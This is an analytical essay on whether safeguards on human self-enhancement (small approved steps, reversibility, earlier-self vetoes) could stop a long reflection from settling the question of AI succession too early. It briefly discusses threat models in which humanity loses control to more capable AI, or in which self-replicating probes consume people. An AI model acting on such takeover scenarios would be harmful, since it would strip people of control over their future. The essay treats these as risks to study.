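# Safeguards on human self-enhancement during a long reflection about AI succession

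## What is a long reflection, and how could enhancement settle its outcome early?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what kind of future is best before taking irreversible steps. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have done the most to promote the idea, and proposed lengths range from a few centuries to a million years or more. People might leave the question of AI succession, or whether AI systems should replace humanity in shaping the future, to such a period.

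People facing a choice of that size might want to become wiser before making it. Some would turn to enhancement, which here means any deliberate change to a person's brain, body or substrate (the physical material on which a mind runs) that raises mental capacities or alters motives. Enhancement might improve their judgment, but it might also change what they care about, or put them so far ahead of everyone else that only their opinion counts. Either of these last two effects would settle the question of AI succession before anyone voted on it. Four safeguards against this appear in scattered essays, philosophy and ordinary practice: enhancing people in small, reversible steps, giving earlier selves a veto over later ones, keeping some populations unenhanced, and making participation voluntary.

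### Ord's and MacAskill's proposal

Ord set out the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the risk that humanity destroys itself or its prospects. He divides the future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, which Ord defines in an excerpt in *What is existential security* as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". It then reflects for as long as it needs to, and finally carries out what it has decided. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from March 2020, Ord compared the first phase to putting out fires and fitting alarms and sprinklers, which anyone would do before sitting down to plan.

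Ord sets out three possible aims for the second phase in a passage quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022). If moral claims can be true, people should look for the true answer about which future is best. If they cannot, people should look for the answer they would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If convergence also proves impossible, they should look for the best compromise among the remaining views. In an endnote, Ord considers people with different worldviews making deals and dividing the galaxies among themselves.

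Estimates of how long the reflection would last differ by a factor of thousands. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford (2019), thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai (2019), and perhaps a million years from MacAskill (2018). MacAskill defends such figures as a small proportion of the future. Ten thousand years out of a billion is the same share as seven hours out of an eighty-year life, which is not long to spend deciding what the life is for. At the upper end of the estimates, a safeguard such as a rule about who may alter their mind would have to hold for longer than any institution has yet lasted.

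In the meantime people would act only in ways that they could later undo, at least where the stakes are greatest. The book left unclear whether the reflection would come before or after someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. In July 2026, *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) proposed a different name for the reflection and a different diagnosis, arguing that humanity's main problem is its own flaws and that more time to think will not by itself cure them. Ord clarified the timing that year, when Dai asked him about it in the comments. Ord said he had pictured the reflection as coming before superintelligence, and thought that MacAskill had too, partly because nobody has to run the risk of building such a system. He added that a well-managed world could make do with narrower tools, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics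 program Mathematica.

Ord also denied that the reflection would freeze technology, and complained that critics such as the economist Robin Hanson attack that proposal instead of his. Only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy, would wait until people could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had found a safer version. He thinks the process would ideally take thousands of years, and puts the upper bound at millions, after which the delay would start to lose an appreciable share of the future.

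Ord did not say whether enhancement counts as radical. A pill that keeps a committee awake is hardly radical. But a treatment that changed the motives of everyone on the committee could alter the future as much as superintelligence would. By Ord's rule, that treatment ought to wait for an assessment, which the committee would have to make before taking it. A review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews pointed out that some philosophical questions are too urgent to leave to the reflection. Which enhancements to permit seems to be another such question.

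Ord is wary of giving the process a formal structure, since philosophy made progress for three thousand years without one. His confidence also rests on his expectation that any traps will develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. Enhancement may be an exception, because it changes the people who are supposed to do the learning. Dai is less optimistic in general. He sees no way to guarantee that the early stages won't go wrong, and he fears that collective overconfidence would lead humanity to end the process too soon.

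In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a halfway condition from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one version of it. MacAskill asks what should follow superintelligence, so the word covers arrangements after the point at which Ord would have people wait. He suggests conditions that include a wide variety of futures staying possible and people having the ability and motivation to reflect on their values. Enhancement could serve the second condition at the expense of the first if it made people better at reflecting but changed them permanently.

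*For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post defending the idea, predicts that AI-assisted thinking will achieve more in a few years than people alone could in a thousand. The reflection would then not need an institution that lasts for millennia, but its speed would make it harder for people to oversee. If five years contained a thousand years' worth of thought, a human overseer who took one day off would miss more than six months' worth.

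### Why AI succession is a candidate for deferral

In his 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained why AI more intelligent than humanity would differ from other inventions. Humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own future because they can think, communicate and learn together. Something more intelligent would displace humans from that position. He estimated about a one-half chance that people build such AI this century and, if they do, about a one-fifth chance that they lose control of the future, for a combined chance of about one tenth.

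That estimate concerns succession by accident. In a deliberate succession, people would decide that AI systems should inherit the future and would give up control to them. People probably could not take it back, because the successors would be more capable and would have to agree.

The decision also depends on questions that philosophers have not settled. *For A Deep Reflection* gives an example from population ethics. Totalism ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare. A critical-level view first subtracts a threshold, *c*, from each person's welfare, so that a life at level *w* adds *w* − *c* to the total. Suppose that the successors create a trillion digital minds, each with a welfare of 1, and that the threshold is 2. A totalist values the result at plus one trillion and a critical-level theorist at minus one trillion. Both views have serious defenders, and acting on the wrong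 one would be a mistake on a galactic scale.

A commenter on Dai's post describes how such a mistake might end. People conclude that they value happiness and send out self-replicating probes to turn the universe into hedonium, a hypothetical form of matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The probes use these people's bodies as raw material too, before anyone can find out that they wanted something else. MacAskill considered a less extreme possibility in 2018. He said it would be reckless to tell capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it, though he has some sympathy for the view that there are moral truths for them to find.

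### Why the deliberators might enhance themselves

Early discussions of the long reflection already allowed for cognitive enhancement. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* opens with a passage from the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, in which civilisation works out what is of value "perhaps with the aid of improved cognitive ability". In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that people having a higher IQ seemed strictly good, everything else being equal, which is an important qualification.

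Ord was more reserved. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he treated transforming humanity into something new as optional, and thought nobody should feel forced into it. By 2026 he took Dai's account of human flaws as an indication of how people would have to change during the reflection, though he may have meant nothing more invasive than education and practice.

Dai explains well why ordinary humans might not trust themselves with the verdict. He argues that people have no workable moral framework, because the leading theories, whether based on consequences, duties or virtues, all have serious problems. He also thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy without realising it. In practice their morality is a status game in which careful thought lowers a person's standing. Much of what they do is driven by a desire for power and rank, which one person can satisfy only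 at another's expense, yet discussions of how to make the future go well rarely mention it. Flattery, infatuation, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily lead them astray. They do not understand what philosophy is, so they do not know how to get better at it. They also underestimate how deep these problems go, so they keep proposing partial solutions.

Dai picked out these flaws because they seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence, and he is probably right about several of them. Greater intelligence might make someone a better philosopher, but it would also help a person who craves status to get it, and help a person who overrates their own judgement to find better arguments for doing so. To fix those faults, people would have to change their motives as well as their capacities, and changing motives could easily go wrong. One commenter suspects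 that the desire for status and power is what gets most people to do anything at all, and does not know what would be left without it. Ord is not sure how to turn "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. Unless someone can say what being good at philosophy means, people can't check whether an enhancement has made them better at it.

Methods of enhancement, some of them still hypothetical, differ greatly in how much they could change a person. Drugs such as stimulants alter brain chemistry, usually for hours at a time. Brain stimulation sends electric current or magnetic pulses through the skull, while implants put electrodes inside it. Genetic editing changes part of the DNA of an embryo, a child or an adult. Uploading, which nobody has yet achieved with a human, would run a person's mind as software copied from the brain. Stocker and Hanson object that people would have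 to make large, irreversible decisions before they were safe enough to start reflecting, and the EA Forum Wiki entry lists cognitive enhancement as one of those decisions.

### Three routes to an early verdict

Leaving a question to later people makes sense only if they will deserve that trust. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI research agenda version 2.1* includes the general question of how likely future decision-makers are to use humanity's "cosmic endowment" in a way that would make people today willing to defer to them. Enhancement could make this less likely in three ways, even if nobody cheats.

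Enhancement may change the people who are doing the judging. Imagine an assembly of a hundred people, forty of whom favour handing the future to AI systems. All hundred take an enhancement that is supposed to sharpen their reasoning, but as a side effect it makes one in five of the opponents feel more warmly towards digital minds. Those twelve switch sides, and the motion passes with fifty-two votes although nobody has offered a new argument. An enhancement that worked as its designers intended could have a similar result. A commenter under *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that everything people learn changes them and frames what they learn next, so slight variants of one reflection process could end in vehement disagreement. Uploading biases the outcome further, because those who agree to it presumably already believe that software can carry a mind, and once uploaded they have strong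 reason to go on believing it.

*Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) lists dangers of this sort under "corruption from within". The heading is based on a remark by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt that some ingredients of a good reflective process might be cancerous and distort it from the inside. A separate heading covers the hijacking of values and beliefs, mainly by bad actors from outside.

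Enhanced people who set out to persuade everyone else would not fit neatly under either heading, because they belong to the process and may be entirely sincere. A reflection is also meant to let people persuade each other, so if the enhanced have found a good argument for AI succession, others ought to hear it and change their minds. But an unenhanced voter who can find no fault in an argument cannot tell from hearing it whether it is sound or its author is much better at arguing than the voter is at spotting mistakes. If Dai is right that people easily fall for plausible philosophy, many voters will not even consider the second possibility.

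Enhanced humans may also come to outnumber or overpower everyone else. Software is easy to copy, so uploads could multiply faster than any biological population. A thousand uploads that doubled their number every year would pass eight billion in twenty-three years, and under a rule of one person, one vote they would then win any vote on which they agreed. They could also take control without a vote. Ord's remark about orangutans applies to enhanced humans as much as to AI, since humans gained control through an advantage in thinking and cooperation. A verdict reached in either way would fall short of Ord's own standard. In a 2020 interview, he said he wanted a consensus that people in a thousand years could still agree with, and contrasted it with a political battle whose outcome reflects who holds power at the time.

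None of this requires hostility. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that people who have reflected at length will come to believe that anyone who still disagrees has not reflected enough, and will lose sympathy for them. That concern was about the unenhanced people who would join such a discussion, and it is stronger when one side really does think faster and remember more.

There may be no single vote to protect. Cotton-Barratt, whom Aldred quotes, doubts that reflection will be a distinct phase, since it could continue into the deep future as new questions arise. On that view, AI succession might come up as separate questions about which systems may own property, hold office, or copy themselves. Each of the three routes could then settle the outcome gradually.

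### Value drift and learning

People's values can change without being corrupted, and a ten-thousand-year reflection that changed nobody's values would be a waste of time. In this report, value drift means a change in what someone cares about that their earlier self would not endorse as learning.

A commenter under Dai's post gives an everyday example of learning. A high-school student is sure she wants to be a doctor, mostly because her parents would be proud of her. She trains for ten years, then discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. She no longer wants to be a doctor, but her high-school self would have wanted to know what she found out and would have accepted it as a reason to change her mind. Joining a cult, which also comes up in the comments, is the other sort of change. A man goes to a meeting to keep a friend company, and after months of flattery and lost sleep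 he signs over his savings and stops speaking to his sister. If his earlier self were shown everything that happened, he wouldn't see any of it as a reason to change.

In a stranger example from the same discussion, someone asks you for the prime factors of a number more than six hundred digits long. You find 2 and 7, then search for a hundred years without finding any others. Your questioner suggests another divisor, you check that it works, and you gladly give up your old answer. He then hypnotizes you with a pocket watch into believing that the answer is 2 × 2, and you thank him for that too. Both revisions feel like progress to you, but a bystander who wasn't hypnotized can multiply two by two and see that the second was drift.

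Another commenter objected that values are unlike prime factors, which are the same whatever procedure anyone uses to find them. On a broadly Humean view, things have value only because people care about them, so the goal is whatever a suitable process of reflection produces, and there is no further fact to check that output against. The objection seems fair, and it makes safeguards harder to design, because the bystander can't check the result with a calculation.

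Asking what the earlier self would endorse is an imperfect substitute. One commenter suggests tying the future to the values of 2026, because if almost everyone later wants something that people in 2026 would hate, an all-consuming ideology has probably taken over society. The same commenter acknowledges that past civilisations that did this would have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives. A devout villager of 1526 would have called the loss of his faith drift, though many of his descendants would call it learning. Whether a change counts as drift or learning depends partly on how much the earlier self gets to find out before judging it.

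### Four tests for a safeguard

Keeping somebody unenhanced, or less enhanced, is therefore only a first step. The four tests below are this reference's own, and none of the writers discussed above has proposed them as a set. Each concerns a less changed party, meaning whoever has been enhanced less than the people whose judgement is in doubt.

1. Can the less changed party notice that the enhanced party's values have changed?
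2. Can it judge whether the change is an improvement?
3. Can it withstand the enhanced party's arguments?
4. Can it stop the enhanced party?

A safeguard has to pass all four, because failing any one makes the other three useless. Suppose the man with the watch has hypnotised your friend, who is about to sign a contract that makes sense only if the enormous number equals 4. You have to see that your friend's belief has changed. You have to know that the new belief is wrong, or you would have interfered just as quickly over the honest divisor. You have to look away when your friend offers to explain and holds out the watch. Finally, you have to be able to take the pen, or your friend will sign anyway.

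If a safeguard had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the four tests, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 41 per cent chance of passing them all. But the chances would probably be correlated. An enhancement large enough to make people's values hard to discern is also likely to make those people hard to argue with and hard to restrain, so the same safeguard might do well with small enhancements and fail every test with large ones.

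In the third test, withstanding an argument means holding out long enough to check it. A party that no argument could move would be useless as a judge, since it would treat every discovery as drift. The tests cover only whether less enhanced people could prevail when they disagree with more enhanced ones, and whether they would know when to. They don't establish that less enhanced people ought to prevail.

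Who that party is depends on the safeguard. If people enhance themselves in approved steps, it is whoever approves the next step. If there is a veto, it is the earlier self, or the document or trustee that represents that self once it is gone. If a population stays unenhanced, it is that population as a whole, and if enhancement is voluntary, it is everyone who declined.

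## Does taking enhancement in small approved steps keep it safe?

Staged enhancement means changing people a little at a time and assessing each change before allowing the next. Doctors raise the dose of an unfamiliar drug similarly. The approach seems sensible, and its best-known defender has thought carefully about why people might have time for it.

### The case for going slowly

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes deliberation from competition. People deliberate when they think about what they want, learn about the world and settle their disagreements. They compete when they make money, run campaigns or fight wars. Competition pushes people towards whatever wins, and Christiano doesn't want it to determine their values. He would have AI systems compete on people's behalf. If those systems can earn money for their owners and keep them safe, the owners can take as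 long as they like to work out their values without falling behind.

Christiano points out that being able to make people much smarter does not oblige anyone to do it, and he thinks people should take the process slowly. The moral changes that people know and trust have come from many of them talking, refining their norms and raising new generations, and he would continue that way. At every stage, people would do more moral philosophy, political philosophy and psychology, in case these help them take the next step wisely. They would change the traits they dislike in themselves piece by piece. He expects explosive economic growth and technology close to its limits within fifty to a hundred years, but still pictures many people now alive changing at a pace they can handle.

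He sees a drawback in sheltering people from competition. At present, a community that reasons badly tends to lose resources to one that reasons well. Without competition, a careless group could spend centuries driving itself mad and lose no resources. He suggests that people might accept temporary, paternalistic restrictions and relax them only after showing a fairly high standard of competence. He has no settled view on this and was thinking of bad reasoning in general, but the idea suits enhancement well. For example, a committee might have to find errors planted in a set of arguments before it could adjust its members' motives.

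Taking enhancement in small approved steps is safe only if AI systems can hold off competition. If they can't, waiting will put people at a disadvantage, and they may race to enhance themselves first.

### Letting each stage approve the next

Christiano made a more specific suggestion in a comment on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The essay examines the theory that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. Carlsmith objects that different ways of idealising a person may lead to different values. Christiano agrees that the theory fails as a definition of goodness but defends it as a rule of thumb for people who are too busy fending off catastrophes to work out what is good. They could look for a version of themselves that they trust more than they trust themselves now, and let that version work out how to improve further. Some versions would approve of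 themselves without deserving it. He hopes to avoid those by taking very small steps, with each version approving the next.

Another reader of the essay gives an everyday example. Someone who is cold, tired and stuck on a philosophy problem should get warm and go to bed. With more money, they might organise a conference. Each step passes the problem to someone better placed to solve it, and nobody would say that a night's sleep corrupts a person's values.

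Christiano (2012) had already worked out a procedure of this kind in detail in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He tried to specify a precise goal for an AI system without first settling what is good, an approach the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity". *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes the proposal as starting with a mathematical model of a single human brain and a specification of the environment it will think in. The modelled person has powerful resources and centuries to reflect, and the AI adopts whatever values they finally choose. Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible", in that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to disaster. He did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

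Enhancement in small approved steps resembles a long reflection with nobody outside it to intervene. Whoever sets it up chooses the starting conditions, and after that the only check on each stage is an earlier stage. One critic of indirect normativity warns that social pressure could make such a process go wrong, and that people could become twisted in ways nobody can yet predict. The critic also notes that these failures are easy to discuss from outside, but the people inside might not notice them happening.

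### The inductive argument

Both proposals rely on an argument by induction:

1. The people at the start are trustworthy.
2. If the people at one stage are trustworthy, they will approve only steps that leave the people at the next stage trustworthy too.
3. Therefore the people at every later stage are trustworthy.

The reasoning is valid, but both premises are doubtful. Dai's list of human flaws is evidence against the first. People could still be trustworthy enough to choose sleep over exhaustion, and the first few steps might be that easy. Christiano himself expects the easy steps to run out quickly. Once people have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, they have to decide which kinds of improvement are best, and he thinks that even choices that look simple involve values. A person has conflicting desires, and an early step can change the balance among them. A treatment that calmed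 people's tempers would improve meetings, but it might also stop a member from objecting to a proposal that would otherwise have made her angry enough to speak up.

As for the second premise, researchers have debated a similar induction for an AI system made of many short-lived copies of one careful person. Proponents hoped to prove that no copy would ever read anything that corrupted its values. A sceptic replied that one copy might have a mistaken philosophical epiphany and pass it on to the others. Running the system several times and averaging the results will cancel out random mistakes, but not a mistake the person is prone to, because every run will make it. The sceptic also pointed out that the system's output goes into the world and returns as part of its later input, so the proof would have to cover the surrounding society.

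Both problems arise with enhancement. If ten committees share a weakness for flattering arguments, their approvals are not independent. And people enhanced at one stage will write the books and train the assessors that teach people at the next stage what "safe" means.

Approvers would also have to judge people unlike any they had met. The writer R. Scott Bakker describes "crash space", where people's mental shortcuts stop working because the systems behind them have changed. Changing the environment causes this in some places, but changing the brain could cause it everywhere at once. One reader of Carlsmith's essay would trust a wiser self only within the range that human evolution has produced. The first enhancement on a schedule could stay in that range, since some unenhanced people already have superb memories, but the thirtieth probably could not.

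### How small losses add up

The induction also needs trust to pass from stage to stage without loss. Suppose each stage answers the same thousand moral questions and agrees with the previous stage on 98 per cent of them. In the simplest model, each step overturns a random 2 per cent of the answers still shared with the first stage, and no answer ever changes back. Agreement with the first stage after *n* steps is then 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 50.3 per cent after 34 steps and 49.3 per cent after 35. The last stage therefore disagrees with the first on most of the questions, even though each stage agreed closely with the one before it. At a generation of twenty-five years per step, this would take 875 years, which is short for a long reflection.

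Now suppose every stage must agree with the start on at least 80 per cent of the questions. After eleven steps, agreement is 80.1 per cent. A twelfth would lower it to 78.5 per cent, so the process stops after the eleventh.

These figures depend on how the changes are distributed. The table shows results for yes-or-no questions under four assumptions about the distribution, all of which meet the rule that neighbouring stages agree on 98 per cent of questions.

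| Which answers change at each step | Agreement with the start after 35 steps | Step at which an 80 per cent minimum halts the process |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty that have never changed before | 30% | 11 |
| A random 2 per cent of those still shared with the start, with no reversals | 49% | 12 |
| A random twenty out of the thousand, with reversals possible | 62% | 13 |
| The same twenty every time, back and forth | 98% | Never |

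Limiting each step therefore does little to limit where people end up. Requiring every stage to stay close to the starting point does limit the total change, but it treats all questions as equally important. People at a later stage could keep their original answers to 999 questions and change only their answer on AI succession. Forbidding changes to that answer would protect it, but then there would be no point in reflecting on it.

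Comparing everyone with the starting point also means counting what they learn as a loss, as the devout villager of 1526 would have done. When the bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned slavery outright in 379, every large civilisation on record had practised it. If his contemporaries had required later generations to stay in 80 per cent agreement with them, abolition would have used up part of the 20 per cent of disagreement allowed.

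The more serious problem is that the least capable stage sets the limit for everyone. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him its ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny machines, but can't explain the appeal in terms he would understand. He could have a world of happy puppies instead, and he can't tell whether choosing it would be prudent or a terrible mistake. People at the start of a long reflection would be in his position whenever a later stage proposed something beyond their understanding. If they always refused, enhancement could only lead to conclusions they could have recognised as sensible at the start.

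People might try to avoid this by choosing a new starting point whenever the process halts. If each round used its full allowance, agreement with the original start would fall to 80 per cent, then 64, 51 and 41, and the original problem would return. They might instead ask the people at the start whether they accept the reasons for a change, whatever they think of the result. That would allow changes that come from learning, but the enhanced people would supply the reasons.

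### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives the classic example of acceptable steps leading to an unacceptable result. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference. Each week he may stay where he is or receive $10,000 to go up one setting, but he may never go back down. Going up always looks worth the money. If he keeps doing it, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly return the money to be back at 0.

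Better information wouldn't solve the self-torturer's problem. In the version set out in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), he can compare the settings every week before he decides. He knows how badly the sequence ends, yet he has no obvious reason to refuse this week's offer. White (2017) finds the same difficulty in deciding whether to have a doughnut. Today's doughnut will give definite pleasure and do negligible harm. A long run of doughnuts isn't worth it, but it is hard to say how that should affect the decision about today's.

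The self-torturer could choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Setting 200 might do, though he would have no good reason to prefer it to 201. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, defends this kind of arbitrariness. His *Integral versus differential ethics* contrasts two ways of judging a sequence of small steps. In differential reasoning, we accept the end result because every step looked right. In integral reasoning, we start from the judgment that the end result is bad and infer that at least one step must be rejected, even if nothing is wrong with that step in itself. In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, he suggests letting an AI's values develop by plausible step-by-step criteria, with an overall criterion that can override those criteria if they take the values too far. The 80 per cent rule is an overall criterion of this kind.

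A commenter objected that when judgements of the steps and of the total conflict, there must be a mistake, and people should find it before deciding which judgement to trust. That is good advice when the conflict comes from bad arithmetic. Armstrong replied that in ethics the conflict is between two sets of values, so people have to choose which parts to give up. For enhancement, his approach also has the practical advantage that a committee can agree on a total limit before anyone has changed, while its members still share a view of what would be too far.

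Quinn's self-torturer has one advantage over enhanced people, because at setting 1,000 he knows that he has made a terrible mistake. If each setting also made him mind pain slightly less and like the device slightly more, he would reach the top in agony and still recommend the device to others. An enhancement that altered motives could work the same way, and people at the later stages would then have no regrets for anyone to learn from.

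### A process that approves itself

Armstrong worries more generally about any process that judges its own results. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* considers reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. People start from their original values and stop when they no longer feel any urge to change, but nothing in that stopping test compares the result with the values they started from. They can therefore settle on a monstrous outlook without being able to tell, because it is perfectly consistent and gives them no urge to change.

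He adds that errors make this more likely. For example, people trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom could work at the balance for centuries, or somebody could make the problem much easier by dropping one of the two values. Armstrong thinks a lost value is unlikely to return, since nobody is left who wants it back. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of losing a given value for good, that value would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred steps.

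One response would be to forbid any step that makes people's morality simpler, but simplification is sometimes progress. A commenter proposed a similar rule, and Armstrong recalled suggesting a similar test himself. Another commenter gives the example of someone who applies one set of moral rules to people of one race and a different set to everyone else. A single set of rules would be simpler and better.

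Some readers doubted that values should converge, since those of human societies never have, and suggested it might be wiser to ask what sort of continuing process people want. This is a fair point about ethics in general, and a long reflection could leave many questions open forever. But it can't leave AI succession open, because people who hand over control may never get another chance to decide. Somebody has to judge when the reflection has gone far enough, and in a chain of approvals the most enhanced people will make that judgment by their own standards.

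Armstrong lists staying close to the starting point as one remedy. For staged enhancement, that means comparing each stage with the start and accepting the drawbacks of doing so.

### Which capacities should come first?

If only about a dozen steps are available, their order matters. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offer a way of sorting proposed enhancements. They ask why, if a change would be such an improvement, humans haven't already evolved to have it. Sometimes there is a good answer:

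- Conditions have changed, so a compromise that suited hunter-gatherers no longer suits people today.
- Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, and people want other things as well.
- People have tools and materials that evolution lacked.

Without an answer of this sort, the change probably has a hidden cost.

Mental energy does well by this standard. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was hard to supply when food was scarce. Many people today would gladly burn more calories to get more mental effort if someone found a safe way to do it. Reducing sleep is more doubtful, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore don't approve wakefulness drugs as readily.

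Changes to motives are harder to judge. Evolution may have given people a craving for status because it helped their ancestors reproduce, and people who care about other things could reasonably want less of it. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this sort of improvement to a mediocre technician turning a new BMW into a device for collecting rain. The technician could never have designed the car, but can still make it better for a purpose its designers didn't have. However, the technician's goal stays the same throughout the job. When people change their own motives, they can also change what they want from the process, so they may end up judging the result by a different standard.

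The heuristic helps people judge whether an enhancement is likely to do more good than harm. It was not meant to detect value drift, but it does suggest an order for the steps. People could begin with stamina, memory and the ability to spot errors, because an unenhanced examiner can test these abilities and mark the answers. They would also help people assess later steps. Changes to motives should come last. Skill at persuasion should also come late, because it makes every later assessment harder.

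Even the early steps might affect values. Someone who remembered every insult perfectly, for example, could become less forgiving. Enhancing abilities before motives also delays the changes that Dai's diagnosis suggests people need most, so they would be cleverer for a long time before they became any less vain. That is dangerous, but starting with motives looks worse. An examiner can find out that a memory treatment has failed by asking the person to recall a list, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a person's ambitions have improved.

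### The four tests

Someone only one step behind is well placed to judge whether a change is an improvement, because they can follow most of what the newest stage is thinking, which a distant ancestor could not. Noticing the change is harder. If people normally change 5 per cent of their answers from one month to the next for no particular reason, a 2 per cent shift caused by a treatment will be difficult to detect. Comparing new answers with a record of the original ones would help, because after twelve such steps the total shift would exceed 21 per cent in the simplest model.

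A small gap also gives the approver a reasonable chance of withstanding the other side's arguments. But the approver has been through all the earlier steps and shares any mistakes they introduced. An approver who is pleased with the earlier enhancements also won't need much persuading to allow another.

The approver can stop the next step only while controlling access to it, and that control passes to people who have had more enhancements. By the thirty-fifth step, the person in charge has already had thirty-four. People one step apart might pass all four tests when compared with each other, even though a comparison between the people at the start and those at the end would fail every test. Comparing each step with the start gives the first people a continuing say, but it requires them to judge minds they understand less and less. If they refuse the twelfth step, they will still be living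 with people who have had eleven enhancements and may see no reason to give them up.

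## Can enhancement be made reversible, and would the enhanced agree to reverse it?

Refusing a twelfth enhancement would achieve more if people could also undo the first eleven. They wouldn't have to judge every change correctly in advance, because they would lose only time if they made a mistake. But some effects of an enhancement can be permanent even when others are easy to undo.

### What people would have to undo

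Physical reversal returns the brain or body to its earlier condition. Psychological reversal undoes the beliefs and motives that a person formed while enhanced. Social reversal undoes what people have built on the enhancement, such as debts, laws and families. For example, someone might take a stimulant, become excited about a business idea and sign a ten-year lease on a warehouse. By the next evening the drug has left her body, but she may still be excited about the idea, and she is still bound by the lease.

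In *No going back?*, the ethicist Jonathan Pugh (2019) distinguishes changes that are merely temporary from those that people can start and stop when they choose, which he calls reversible in a "full-blooded" sense. A cold, for example, is temporary, but a person can't choose to end it on the morning of an exam. Delegates who had to be back to normal for a vote on a set date would need full-blooded reversibility.

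Drugs vary greatly in how reversible their effects are. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) gives half-lives for psychoactive drugs, the time it takes for the amount in the body to fall by half, that range from a few hours to several weeks. About 3 per cent of a drug remains after five half-lives, so one with a half-life of four hours is nearly gone in twenty hours, while one with a half-life of two weeks takes ten weeks. Stopping may also cause withdrawal, and some drugs leave lasting changes in the brain. A person tested too soon after stopping might therefore be neither enhanced nor back to normal.

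Deep brain stimulation wears off faster. A device in the chest sends current through electrodes deep in the brain, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and most of its effects fade within hours of switching it off. But the electrodes leave scars, and the brain may adapt to years of current. Pugh discusses a study in which patients who had received stimulation for more than four and a half years kept some of the benefits when it was switched off. An earlier study had found no such effect after six months of stimulation. An enhancement that people could undo in its first year might therefore be permanent by its fifth, long before the end of a reflection that would last for centuries.

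Heritable genetic editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. A person born with such an edit has no unenhanced past to return to. Doctors might one day restore the original gene in some of her cells, but that would not rebuild the brain with which she formed all her beliefs. Her family could remove the edit from later embryos, which would restore the family's genes but not change her. This irreversibility is one argument for banning heritable edits outright.

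Whether uploading can be reversed depends largely on whether the scan destroys the original brain. If it does, physical reversal is impossible, but someone could restart a copy of the software saved on the first day, which would have none of the knowledge, beliefs or motives that the upload acquired later. The current upload might object that this amounts to killing her and waking a different, though closely related, person, and it is hard to see why she would be wrong. If the scan leaves the brain intact, the original person is still unenhanced and needs no reversal. But two people now have a claim to the same house, spouse and vote, and switching off the upload to restore the earlier arrangement might be murder.

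Whatever the technology, enhancement becomes socially harder to reverse the longer people wait. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggest that a smarter population might rewrite its school curricula and adopt more complicated tax rules. They regard these as modest, one-off adjustments. But reversal would require similar adjustments, and anyone who returned to ordinary intelligence would have to file taxes under rules designed for smarter people.

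### A patient who chose to lose his judgement

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he received brain electrodes, stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his Dutch medical team adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement became so bad that he could not leave his bed. The team could find no setting in between, so they had to ask him which of the two states he wanted.

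The patient could live in a nursing home without stimulation, clear-minded but severely disabled, or on a psychiatric ward with stimulation, manic but able to move about and manage everyday tasks. After a long ethical evaluation, the doctors judged him competent to decide while the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

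The doctors reasoned that the patient should decide while he was competent, and that his decision should also apply when he was manic. This was sensible, since he could not weigh the options at all while manic. Pugh sees another merit in the procedure, which is that the patient had been through both conditions and so knew what he was choosing. Pugh treats the mania as an example of what the philosopher Laurie Paul calls a transformative experience, one that changes a person deeply and that they cannot know from the inside until they have had it. An operation that destroyed brain tissue would have committed the patient to the result before he knew what it was like. Turning down the current restored his judgement but left his debts unpaid, so physical reversal did not bring social reversal.

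This man returned to his right mind and then chose to leave it, which refutes the generalisation that people will choose to stay in their right minds once reversal has restored them. His case can't show how often people would make the same choice, or that he valued being manic. He accepted mania so that he could move, whereas a healthy committee member deciding whether to give up an enhancement would not be facing years in bed.

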